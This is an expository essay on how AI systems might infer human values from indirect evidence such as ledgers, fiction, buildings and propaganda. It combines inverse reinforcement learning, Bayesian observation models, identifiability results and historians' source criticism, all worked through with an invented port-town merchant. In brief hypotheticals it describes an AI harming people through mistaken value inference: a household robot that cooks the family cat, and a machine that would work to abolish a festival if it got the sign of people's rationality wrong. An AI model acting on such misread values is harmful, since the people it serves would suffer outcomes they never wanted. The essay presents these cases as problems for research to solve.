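# Inferring Human Values from Records, Fiction, Artefacts and Deliberate Falsehood

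## What indirect evidence about values is

Indirect evidence about values is material that people made for their own purposes and from which an observer can infer what they cared about. Examples include account books, diaries, laws, novels, tools, buildings and propaganda. Historians and archaeologists have long used such evidence. More recently, it has drawn interest from researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. A system that acts for people needs some idea of what they want, and people cannot state all of it.

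Suppose the archive of a port town holds four things from the same decade: a cloth merchant's ledger, a novel by a local author, the plan of the merchant's house and a government poster urging citizens to save. From the ledger, a machine could learn that the merchant bought wax candles when tallow cost a third as much, and that he gave money to the hospital every quarter. It could not learn from those entries alone whether he gave out of pity or because the guild published donors' names. The plan puts the largest room on the street side and the kitchen in the cellar, so somebody spent money on a room for visitors that could have gone on a better kitchen for the cook. In the novel, a daughter refuses a rich suitor and the neighbours condemn her. The events are invented, but the author expected readers to find them believable. The poster shows that a ministry wanted citizens to save, and a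 ministry has little reason to print such a poster if they are already saving.

### Values, preferences and rewards

A value is something that a person or group cares about for its own sake, and it is stable enough to explain many of their choices. A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another, such as wax candles above tallow ones. The value behind that preference might be comfort or status among guests, and an observer can infer it only by asking what would best explain this choice together with many others. To represent the inferred values in a form a machine can use, AI researchers usually write a reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is for the person whose values the system models.

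Alignment research often conflates values with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample is skewed toward preference-based work because they drew it from work citing four well-known papers on training models with human preferences or feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss the "thick" content of values, the part that describes as well as ranks. For example, a person may dislike both cruelty and rudeness, but a ranking will not show how the two differ.

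The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses the word "preferences" because "values" makes readers think of moral verdicts, and he wants a word that also covers trivial matters such as pizza. In his account, if you watched two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, your preference would be the life you would pick. A preference between whole lives includes most of what people mean by values. But archives record only smaller decisions, such as a choice of candles.

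### Why researchers want it

Direct evidence is an answer, rating or instruction that a person gives in order to tell the system what they want, as when a paid rater marks one of two chatbot replies as the better. Indirect evidence is any trace of human activity that nobody made for that purpose. (Russell uses "indirect" more narrowly, for what reaches a machine through records and objects instead of through its own cameras and keyboards.)

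Indirect evidence is far more plentiful than direct evidence. The written record has millions of authors, whereas the papers that Smart and colleagues read usually had fewer than 100 human raters, where they gave a number. Indirect evidence also covers matters that nobody would think to state. Russell imagines a household robot that finds the children hungry and the refrigerator empty, and cooks the cat. No owner would have thought to forbid this, but a machine could have learned from a few family letters that it was wrong. The coverage is limited, however. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices that people actually face. Russell said something similar in a talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), where he noted that machines will stay uncertain about human preferences in whole areas where nobody has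 any experience.

Indirect evidence is also evidence that nobody produced for the machine. A person who knows that a system is learning from them may change what they do. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats this as a resource, since the person can set out to teach. The person can equally set out to mislead. The merchant could do neither, because he never imagined such a machine. He did write for other readers, though, such as partners, heirs and perhaps a tax collector, and writing for a tax collector would have biased his ledger.

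### Russell's case for the written record

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles for building machines that benefit people. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell's earlier slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, use "values" where the book uses "preferences", and call behaviour the "best" source where the book calls it the "ultimate" one. "Ultimate" is a stronger claim. Russell defends it by arguing that it is probably meaningless to say a preference exists if it would make no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical. This argument includes hypothetical choices, but an archive holds only actual ones.

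Writing records behaviour and is itself something people do. In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) remarked that most of what people write about is "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". The book repeats the remark and extends it to Sumerian and Egyptian records of copper traded for barley, which give at least some insight into what people wanted more of.

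People's reactions to behaviour matter as much as the behaviour itself. A machine given only a list of officials taking bribes might infer that the town approved of bribery, and angry letters to the magistrate would correct that inference. Russell's slides accordingly list both behaviour and people's attitudes towards it among the reasons for optimism. In an essay for Edge, an online forum for scientists, he compared this with customary international law, which requires both that states habitually act in a certain way and that they do so from a sense of obligation.

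All this reading would give the machine a starting point. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Russell said that people learn about one another partly by reading about the choices characters make in novels, and that machines could build "a general prior about human preferences" from such material. A prior is the set of probabilities that someone holds before seeing the evidence in a particular case. The machine would then refine this prior for each person. If it learned that somebody was a vegan and then that the same person had voted for Trump, it would have to reconcile the two. Russell would also have the machine look beyond books. A visitor from another planet could look into empty houses and infer, from carpets on the floors and vases kept away from table edges, that the inhabitants like softness and dislike breakages.

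Interpretation is the weak point. Russell grants that the record includes propaganda, fiction and "the ravings of lunatics", and advises that machines treat communications as moves in a game, by players who may have no reason to be honest and may be deluded even when they are. This advice is sound, but it does not remove the difficulty. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, summarising Russell's book, thought that a model relating preferences to behaviour "sounds extremely hard to get completely right". Shah allows that people might correct the mistakes of a suitably uncertain machine as they come up, but is not sure that this would be enough. The merchant is in no position to make such corrections.

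### The observation model

Using a trace as evidence requires an observation model, an explicit account of how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis about people's values. Russell's 80,000 Hours interview gives an example. A passer-by sees someone withdraw money from a cash machine, step back and do the whole thing again. The person might be trying to get round the limit on a single transaction. Then the passer-by notices a camera and realises that this is an actor in a film. An actor doing another take is much more likely to repeat every movement than someone who wants cash.

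Numbers make the reasoning exact. Suppose, in another invented case, that a diary laments a missed festival. A writer who valued the festival would leave such an entry with probability 0.6. A writer who did not would leave it with probability 0.2, from convention perhaps, or because a devout aunt read the diary. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, so here it is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

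odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A reader who began at even odds ends at 3 to 1, which is 75%. One who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, ends at 3 to 9, which is 25%. The entry triples both readers' odds, but the sceptic remains doubtful.

If an author would have written the same text whatever he valued, the text has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader learns nothing about his values from it. Suppose every merchant in a town heads each page of his ledger "In the name of God". A thousand such pages are no evidence that one of these merchants was devout. A missing heading can be evidence, though. If devout merchants instead write the heading 99% of the time and indifferent ones 95%, its presence favours devotion by a ratio of only about 1.04, while its absence favours indifference by 5 to 1. Volume therefore matters less than the argument from abundance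 suggests. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the record would have been different if people had cared about different things.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, objects to the assumption that observers can infer values from behaviour. One example, from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is that the same contraction of an eyelid may be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and an observer cannot tell which from the movement alone. Another is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfighting in Bali, where a man might stake a substantial part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that was visibly outmatched. An observer who assumes that gamblers want money would call this a blunder. Geertz, who had done fieldwork in Indonesia, understood the bets as a matter of allegiance and saving face.

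Such a bet is unlikely if the man wants money and quite likely if he wants to stand by his allies. So Geertz was also inferring values from behaviour, but with a better hypothesis. The objection has force here because a likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and a machine whose only information about the town comes from its archive may never generate the right one.

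Schmer-Galunder also argues that different values cannot be put on a common scale without distortion, since nobody replaces a treasured friend with another person of equivalent social function. This counts against reward functions, which put everything on one scale. It does not apply to the diary calculation, which gives a probability that the writer valued the festival without placing the festival's value on a common scale.

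### Whose values

The merchant's house plan could be evidence about at least five parties. The maker is the architect, who may simply have liked large front rooms. The patron is the merchant, who paid and could have refused. The audience is the visitors he hoped to impress. The wider society is the town, where a room like that did impress people. The fifth party is people now living, whom the machine has to serve and who may well prefer a large kitchen.

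The same item can be evidence for a value in one party and against it in another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ministry keen on thrift prints the savings poster with probability 0.5 and an indifferent ministry with probability 0.05. The ratio is 10, which is strong evidence that the ministry is keen on thrift. Citizens who already save gladly would seldom prompt such a poster, so suppose its probability is 0.1 if they do and 0.4 if they do not. That ratio is a quarter, which lowers the probability that the citizens are keen savers from 50% to 20% for a reader who started at even odds.

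Inferring a society's values takes more work than inferring an individual's. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme by Liscio and colleagues in which researchers identify the values that matter in a society, estimate how each member ranks them, and combine the rankings into one. Researchers can seldom estimate every member's ranking from an archive, because most members left nothing in it. The few who do appear are not typical. Answering questions after the TED talk, Russell called books "very biased in the evidence they contain", citing their focus on kings, princes and elite white men.

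Historical records are even less direct evidence of what living people value. Schmer-Galunder writes that historical data encode what people expressed under conditions that may no longer exist, and the merchant's descendants may never have heard of the festival. Russell's scheme partly handles this, because it uses the archive only as a prior, which a living person's own conduct can overrule. Much of the field has not yet considered the problem. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed named no particular group whose values they meant. They also report that 53% treated values as static, but that figure is much less reliable because their annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

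Anyone who uses a machine to infer values from the merchant's archive therefore has to work in order. They first need a model of how people choose, so that candles and bets can count as evidence for or against a value. The main technical source of such models is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Next, they have to check where each record came from and who is missing from it. They then need a different way of reading each kind of source, such as ledgers, novels and house plans. After that, they have to account for deceit, since the ministry, the novelist and perhaps the merchant himself had reasons to show something other than what they felt. Only then does it make sense to combine the evidence, test the result on material the machine has not seen, and decide whether the machine should act on what it has inferred.

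## From observed choices to a hypothesis about values

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. It is harder to use for scrambling an egg, because nobody knows what reward function to write. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from a cook's behaviour.

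Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described a person's circumstances as a Markov decision process. Such a process has a set of situations, called states, the actions open to the person in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It also has a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that determines what the person does in each state. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy was the best available and asked which reward functions would make it so.

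Far too many reward functions can explain the same observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits anybody. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour scores clearly higher than every alternative. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report the main objection, which is that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, and an observer's list of what matters always omits something the person cared about. A carter who takes the slow road one day in ten does not score higher than every alternative under a reward for speed. Later methods therefore treat each action as evidence that makes some reward functions more probable than others. Economists had arrived at nearly the same mathematics in the 1980s, while trying to predict how people would respond to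 new policies.

### The noisy-choice model

The usual observation model for choices assumes that people tend to pick better options but do not always do so:

probability of choosing c = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(x)) over every option x in C

Here C is the set of options open to the person, c is one of them, and r(c) is its reward. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, all options are equally likely. When β is very large, the person picks the best one almost every time.

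Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. In early Bayesian versions of inverse reinforcement learning, it represents mistakes. Economists usually interpret it as reasons known to the chooser but not to the observer. A household that works during a festival may have misjudged, or it may need the money to pay a doctor for a sick child. The formula is the same in both cases, but correcting the household would be kind only in the first.

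Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of households in the port town choose a festival over a day's work. Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for the other cancels the sum, which leaves

0.7 / 0.3 = exp(β × (r(festival) − r(work)))

Taking logarithms gives β times the difference in reward as ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β is 1, the festival is better than work by 0.85. If β is 2, it is better by 0.42, because more reliable choosers produce the same split from a smaller difference. If β is −1, the difference is −0.85, and the households tend to choose what they like less. The 70% figure fits all three values of β equally well.

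An observer who doesn't know whether β is 1 or 2 can still work out that a household cares twice as much about one thing as about another, provided the same β governs all its choices. Comparisons between households are less reliable, because two households may choose identically even though one cares half as much and chooses more carefully. Getting the sign of β wrong would be a disaster, because a machine would then work to abolish the festival.

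These rewards still only rank options. To get closer to values, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as company, income and rest, and infer the weights from many choices. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, borrow an example from negotiation theory that shows why this helps. One friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, so their preferences conflict. If the first cares about spice and the second about noodles, a Thai restaurant suits them both.

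The method works well when the options are clear. Ziebart and colleagues used a version of it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out set of trips. Rawat and Rust also describe a route-preference model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. A road map shows every route a driver could have taken, but an archive has no comparable list of the options people had.

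### Reading a ledger entry as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the formula to behaviour that does not look like a choice. If someone switches a robot off when they could have let it carry on, the robot can infer that they preferred it standing still to whatever it was about to do. To use behaviour this way, an observer has to specify what the person chose, what they could have chosen instead, and what each option would have led to. Jeon and colleagues call the link from options to consequences a grounding function. They apply the scheme to spoken instructions and even to the state of a room, though for speech it assumes that the speaker is not choosing words to deceive.

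In their work on robots, the consequences are things a robot might do. For an archive, the consequences have to be events in the life of the person who left the record. The cloth merchant's quarterly gift to the hospital, which he made through the guild, might come from pity or from a wish to see his name on the guild's published list. Suppose first that his only alternative was to give nothing. Let the gift have a reward of 1 under both hypotheses and giving nothing a reward of 0, ignore the cost, and set β at 2. The formula then gives the gift a probability of 0.88 under either motive. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the entry is no evidence about his motive.

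Now suppose the hospital also had an alms box where people gave anonymously. The box has a reward of 1 for a man moved by pity, the same as giving through the guild, and 0 for a man who wants to be seen, the same as giving nothing. The probability of a gift through the guild is now 0.47 for the first man and 0.79 for the second. One entry for such a gift favours vanity over pity by about 1.7 to 1, and four favour it by about 8 to 1 if the donor decided afresh each quarter. If he left a standing order with his clerk, the four entries record one decision and the ratio stays at 1.7.

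The ledger entry is the same in both versions, and the ledger does not mention the alms box. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer may misjudge an unstated set of options and so infer the wrong reward. Archives usually leave the options unstated, so much of the work of reading a ledger is finding out from other records what else its owner could have done.

### Constraint mistaken for preference

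People may choose something because the alternative was expensive or impossible. Suppose a household in the port eats barley bread at 80% of its meals and wheat bread at the rest. If the two cost the same, β times the difference in reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of barley. But suppose a tax makes the wheat loaf twopence dearer. If we measure reward in pence and set β to 1, barley's advantage of 1.39 includes the twopence saved, so its advantage in taste is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61. The household therefore prefers the taste of wheat, and the same formula predicts that without the tax it would eat barley at only 35% of its meals.

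If the town's bakers sold no wheat, barley would be the only option in C. The household would choose barley with probability 1 whatever it liked, so a lifetime of buying barley would be no evidence that it liked barley. Ignorance can have the same effect, as when a family does not know that a baker across the river sells untaxed wheat.

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so what Danes drive reflects the tax as well as their tastes. Rawat and Rust recount how Gillingham and colleagues included the tax in a model of the Danish car market and estimated buyers' preferences while accounting for it. When they simulated a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol, most citizens were better off, tax revenue rose and carbon emissions fell. The tax on new cars had varied little, so these conclusions depend heavily on the model being right.

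For the barley eaters, the useful records are price lists, tax rolls and market regulations, especially from years when the wheat tax changed. If barley sales collapsed when the tax was lifted, the townspeople had wanted wheat. If sales held steady, they either liked barley or had come to like it.

### Choices that unfold over time

Many choices pay off only later, which brings a further ambiguity. Anyone can change a reward function r into a different one, r′, without changing the best behaviour, by setting

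r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

Here s is the present state, a is the action, γ is the discount factor and h is any rule that gives each state a number. The new reward function rewards the person early for reaching a promising state and subtracts that reward later. Suppose the merchant puts a coin in a chest each week towards his daughter's dowry. One reward function could give him nothing until the wedding, while another gives him a little for each coin and deducts it later. With suitable amounts, both predict the same saving.

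The two reward functions can predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If thieves began emptying the chest every night, a man who cared only about the wedding would stop adding coins, but a man with the second reward function would continue, because he finds the act itself rewarding. A machine that fitted the wrong function would predict the man's behaviour well until the thefts began, and then its predictions would fail.

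Recent work describes the extent of this ambiguity precisely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that expert behaviour identifies the reward only up to a change of this kind, even when the discount factor and how the environment works are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can also vary in situations the person never reaches. An archive from a town that never had a famine therefore does not determine what its people would have given up in one.

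Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching that person in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways. A historian might compare a merchant's accounts from before and after a harbour silted up, provided the merchant's values stayed the same. Alternatively, the observer can assume the reward of one action in every state. In a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting at zero. This is convenient, but a wrong assumption gives wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly.

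Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that under any of the standard models of choice, an error about the discount factor or about how actions lead to consequences, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This worst-case result does not show that typical inferences go so badly wrong. Still, some error is unavoidable with historical records, because nobody knows exactly how heavily, for example, a merchant discounted the future in a plague year.

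### Why behaviour does not separate values from errors

So far we have assumed that β is positive, meaning that people pursue what they want with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn this from behaviour as well. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes bias, forgetfulness and arithmetic mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

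Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. The festival households' choices are therefore consistent with any values. More records would not help, because the result holds even if the machine knows exactly what people would do in every situation.

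The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that three useless explanations are among the simplest:

- The households want nothing, and this is just how they behave.
- They want to do exactly what they do, and always succeed.
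- They want to do the opposite of what they do, and always fail.

Each of these needs only a program for the behaviour itself plus a few lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to generate the behaviour. The true one is probably longer, because it also has to include the details of the planner's biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

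The true explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite of what the true explanation says and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The reversed version predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. The case in which β is −1 is an example.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the useless explanations and the reversed twin, given a reasonable choice of programming language. They conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the useless ones, and support this with examples of bias and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even if the conjecture were false, the reversed twin would be enough to make Occam's razor fail.

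Their poker example shows how ordinary the problem can be. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards could settle which explanation is right, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

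People judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine needs some too, which leaves open the question of which ones to give it.

### Three kinds of added assumption

One option is to measure people's reliability where their aim is hardly in doubt and apply the result to other choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers wanted to win the game. The researchers could then use where servers aimed the ball to infer what the servers believed about their own chances. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

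The same approach could fix β for the festival households. Suppose they can sell eggs at either of two stalls whose prices differ by a penny, and they choose the better price 88% of the time. Counting reward in pence, β is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The festival is then worth roughly two-fifths of a penny more to them than the day's work. This gives the reward a scale, and the positive sign rules out the reversed twin. The approach assumes that the households wanted the penny, a normative assumption that few people would dispute. It also assumes that they choose festivals as carefully as they sell eggs, which is much less obvious.

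Researchers can also model particular errors. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which a reward d days away is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. A higher k means a more impatient person. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so they plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

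In one test, a simulated walker chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, so a simple count favours doughnuts. But on the way to the café, the walker took a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who would rather eat at the café but expects to give in when passing the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% (plus or minus seven points) agreed, which is too close to an even split to tell us much. A second test asked people to explain single trips in their own words. The model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched those of the human judges, and included false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open.

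With a model like this, researchers can infer that someone who smokes every day may want to stop. But the model can correct only for errors that researchers have thought to include, and it is still built on the assumption that people are trying to get what they want. Human judgement is also a doubtful standard for testing such a model, because the judges may share the error it is meant to correct. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other 2024 models with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did, and people make the same mistake about one another.

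Inexperience causes a different kind of error, one that fades as the person learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to pursue it. They proved that some methods work if the learner improves in certain well-defined ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings. A merchant's first ledgers in a new trade may therefore be usable, but only if the reader doesn't assume he was already an expert.

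Biology offers a third kind of assumption. Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of cultural evolution. They list attachment, loss, anger, territoriality and play among the emotions people share with other mammals. A machine that began with these as its prior would need fewer observations and would have a reason to reject the reversed twin, since a mother who feeds her child very probably does not want it to starve. Sarma and Hay imagine such a machine gradually working out the cultural part from all of literature and cinema.

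They report no experiment. A mammalian prior gives no information about wax candles or guild lists, and it must be based on what mammals feel, not what evolution favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann, discussing a related proposal, insist that human goals are not evolution's goals. Biology is most useful for determining the sign of strong and common desires, while egg prices and models of temptation can help with the smaller desires that fill most archives.

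### Hypotheses from language models

All these methods weigh hypotheses that someone has to supply, and language models can suggest candidates. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes what a person might prefer and what they would probably do given each preference. The system then compares these predictions with what the person did and updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

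The researchers tested the system on simulated people choosing restaurants, some of which were closed. Restaurant preferences are much easier to guess than the motives behind a Balinese cockfight. In the first study, the system proposed a range of possible preferences and drew sensible conclusions from the choices. In the second, the researchers compared versions of the system with an exact Bayesian calculation, but gave all of them the same list of hypotheses, so the comparison tested how well the system weighs explanations, not whether it would propose the right one.

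*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that lists possible goals in ordinary language, assigns each a probability, and revises the list as a conversation goes on. The format would suit an archive, since a historian can criticise "he gave so that the guild would print his name" more easily than a column of weights. But the system learns from a person's replies, which the merchant can't give.

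Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimate how rational people are. If a model with this bias predicts what a person would do under each hypothesis, it will treat the person's errors as evidence of what they wanted. It might infer that the smoker likes smoking and that the walker likes doughnuts. The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Researchers can check by having a model predict recorded decisions whose aim is known, such as the sale of eggs, before they rely on it for decisions whose aim is unknown.

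## Checking where a record comes from and whom it represents

The calculations so far took it for granted that the merchant made the gifts in his ledger. But a clerk may have rewritten the ledger for a lawsuit, or a grandson may have forged it to give the family a charitable past. A machine that inferred pity from either version would go wrong however well it modelled choice. Historians guard against this with source criticism, a procedure for establishing who made a document, when, why, from what information and with what motive to deceive. The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set it out in a manual of 1898. A machine, or the person supervising it, could follow the main steps:

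1. Establish who made the document, when and where.
2. Trace how it reached the archive, and look for passages that someone added, cut or changed on the way.
3. Find out what its author copied, and group texts that go back to the same original.
4. Break the document into single statements, and ask whether the author could have known each one.
5. Ask what reason the author had to make the statement if it was false.
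6. Compare it with statements by people who observed the same thing independently.
7. Write down how far to trust each statement, and keep that estimate attached whenever anyone uses it.

The procedure judges statements one at a time because a witness can be reliable on one matter and unreliable on another. The medievalist Marc Bloch (1949), in *Apologie pour l'histoire ou Métier d'historien*, would trust a doctor more about a patient's appearance than about the furniture in the sickroom.

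Anyone inferring values from a record has to separate lies from mistakes. Langlois and Seignobos thought this seldom worth doing, because they wanted to know what had happened, and a false statement misleads a historian equally either way. Suppose the merchant wrote that his money had cured forty patients. If he believed this but was wrong, the entry is poor evidence about the hospital but fair evidence that he cared about the patients. If he made up the number to impress the guild, he probably cared about something else.

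### Forgery and tampering

Historians can date or authenticate a document only by comparing it with other evidence. Suppose a charter bears a twelfth-century date, but every known original from that century is on parchment and the charter is on paper. Its wording and letter shapes are also wrong for the period. Historians would call it a forgery. If the charter had no date, they would use the same comparison to date it.

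Comparison can also lead a historian to reject a genuine document because it is unusual. When Bloch wrote, the oldest known charter in French rather than Latin dated from 1204. If one dated 1180 turned up, he said, a historian should check whether its French matches the literature of that time and whether the institutions it mentions existed then. A machine that discards outliers needs a similar second check, or it will discard the records of people whose values were ahead of their neighbours'.

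Forgeries often come in groups that support one another. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Michel Chasles showed the French Academy of Sciences letters in which Pascal stated the law of gravitation before Newton. An English scholar objected that the letters used measurements made years after Pascal's death. Chasles's supplier, the forger Vrain-Lucas, then produced letters in which Galileo passed the measurements to Pascal. In one of them, dated 1641, Galileo complained that writing tired his eyes, although he had been blind since 1637. Vrain-Lucas responded with a letter reporting that Galileo had only just lost his sight. Because the letters agreed with one another, a useful check has to draw on documents from outside the suspect batch.

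Even a record from a respectable archive can be forged. *Becoming a Historian*, a guide for researchers, reports that The National Archives in Britain turned out to hold 29 forged papers about British policy in the Second World War.

Tampering can be worse than forgery for someone studying values, because the author and date are right. The same guide describes the memoirs of Edmund Ludlow, from the mid-seventeenth century. A later editor, a militant rationalist, took out the religious fervour. Readers accepted the secular tone as Ludlow's own until somebody found a manuscript version. A machine with only the printed text would have missed his religion, which may have mattered most to him.

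Langlois and Seignobos considered extreme distrust almost as harmful as extreme credulity. Their example was the Jesuit scholar Hardouin, who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks.

### Whether the author knew, and why he might lie

An author may have been badly placed to observe an event, or may have written about it years later from memory. Some officials described ceremonies from the printed programme without attending. Other statements are about things that nobody could observe directly. A chronicler who writes that the whole town loved the festival has generalised from the people he met, and the reader needs to know who they were. Langlois and Seignobos thought criticism could reach only one final verdict, that a statement is worthless if its author could have had no information about the matter.

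They also listed the usual motives for lying. An author may want a practical advantage, or have to fill in an official form that does not fit the facts. He may favour his own party, be vain, or want to please the public or tell a better story. They advised readers to ask what the author thought he would gain, since his idea of an advantage may differ from the reader's. They also reminded readers that people lie on behalf of a family, a church or a country.

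People's wish to please the public makes their values especially hard to infer. Some medieval churchmen, when elected to high office, first declared themselves unworthy and refused it. Historians long admired their humility, until they compared cases and found that the refusal was a convention. Humble and ambitious men both used the formula, so it was weak evidence of humility, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same was true of the words "In the name of God" that the merchants wrote at the top of every page.

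### When a lie is improbable

Langlois and Seignobos gave three signs that an author was probably not lying. His statement may have worked against the effect he wanted to produce. The public may have been able to catch a lie easily. Or he may not have cared about the matter.

Lawyers call a damaging admission a statement against interest. Suppose the merchant tells his brother in a letter that he gave to the hospital only to see his name on the guild's list. To use invented numbers, the probability that he would write this is 0.1 if it is true, since people seldom admit such things, and 0.005 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 20. But if his brother admires men who know how to get noticed, a merchant who gave out of pity might pretend to have been calculating. If the probability of that is 0.05, the same letter has a likelihood ratio of only 2.

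Langlois and Seignobos themselves warned that a reader may mistake a boast for a confession. Their example is Charles IX of France, who claimed responsibility for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in 1572, a claim they held was false and a source of pride to him. A Protestant who accuses other Protestants may likewise be attacking a rival sect. They therefore limited the test to cases where the reader knows exactly what effect the author wanted and which group he cared about most.

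Fear of being caught restrains authors who keep their readers in mind, but it does little to restrain angry or careless ones. It also protects much better against false statements that other people can check. The merchant's neighbours could check whether he had paid for a hospital bed, but not whether he had done it out of pity.

Indifference protects the details that an author mentions in passing. Even a liar has to set his story in surroundings that readers will recognise. If a man lies about where he was on the day of the festival and adds that all the shops were shut, the shops were probably shut. That is good evidence that the town stopped work for the festival. It is hardly evidence about the man's own values, because the detail is trustworthy only to the extent that he did not care about it. (Langlois and Seignobos applied similar reasoning, with more restrictions, to background details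 in novels and poems.)

### Witnesses in spite of themselves

Bloch divided historical evidence into intentional testimony and the evidence of "witnesses in spite of themselves". Herodotus's history is intentional testimony, because he wrote it so that people would learn about great deeds and remember them. The second kind comes from people who did not mean to inform historians. Egyptians, for example, placed guides to the afterlife in tombs for the dead to recite and the gods to hear, and medieval monks kept a papal letter of exemption to show to any bishop who interfered.

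Historians increasingly rely on unintentional evidence. Bloch thought it was no less prone to lies than intentional testimony, but that its makers had not designed those lies to deceive posterity. He also found unintentional evidence inside intentional testimony. He estimated that at least three-quarters of early medieval saints' lives contain nothing solid about the saints, yet they are invaluable evidence of how people lived and thought at the time of writing.

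Ledgers and court records are only partly free of this problem. In many medieval charters, lords claimed to free their serfs out of pure charity, but historians can compare these charters with the bills the serfs paid. The charter was written for display and the bill to collect money, so the bill is better evidence of the lord's motive. A single ledger can serve both display and practical use. A merchant might understate his sales to a tax collector, but he had no reason to misstate how many candles he bought.

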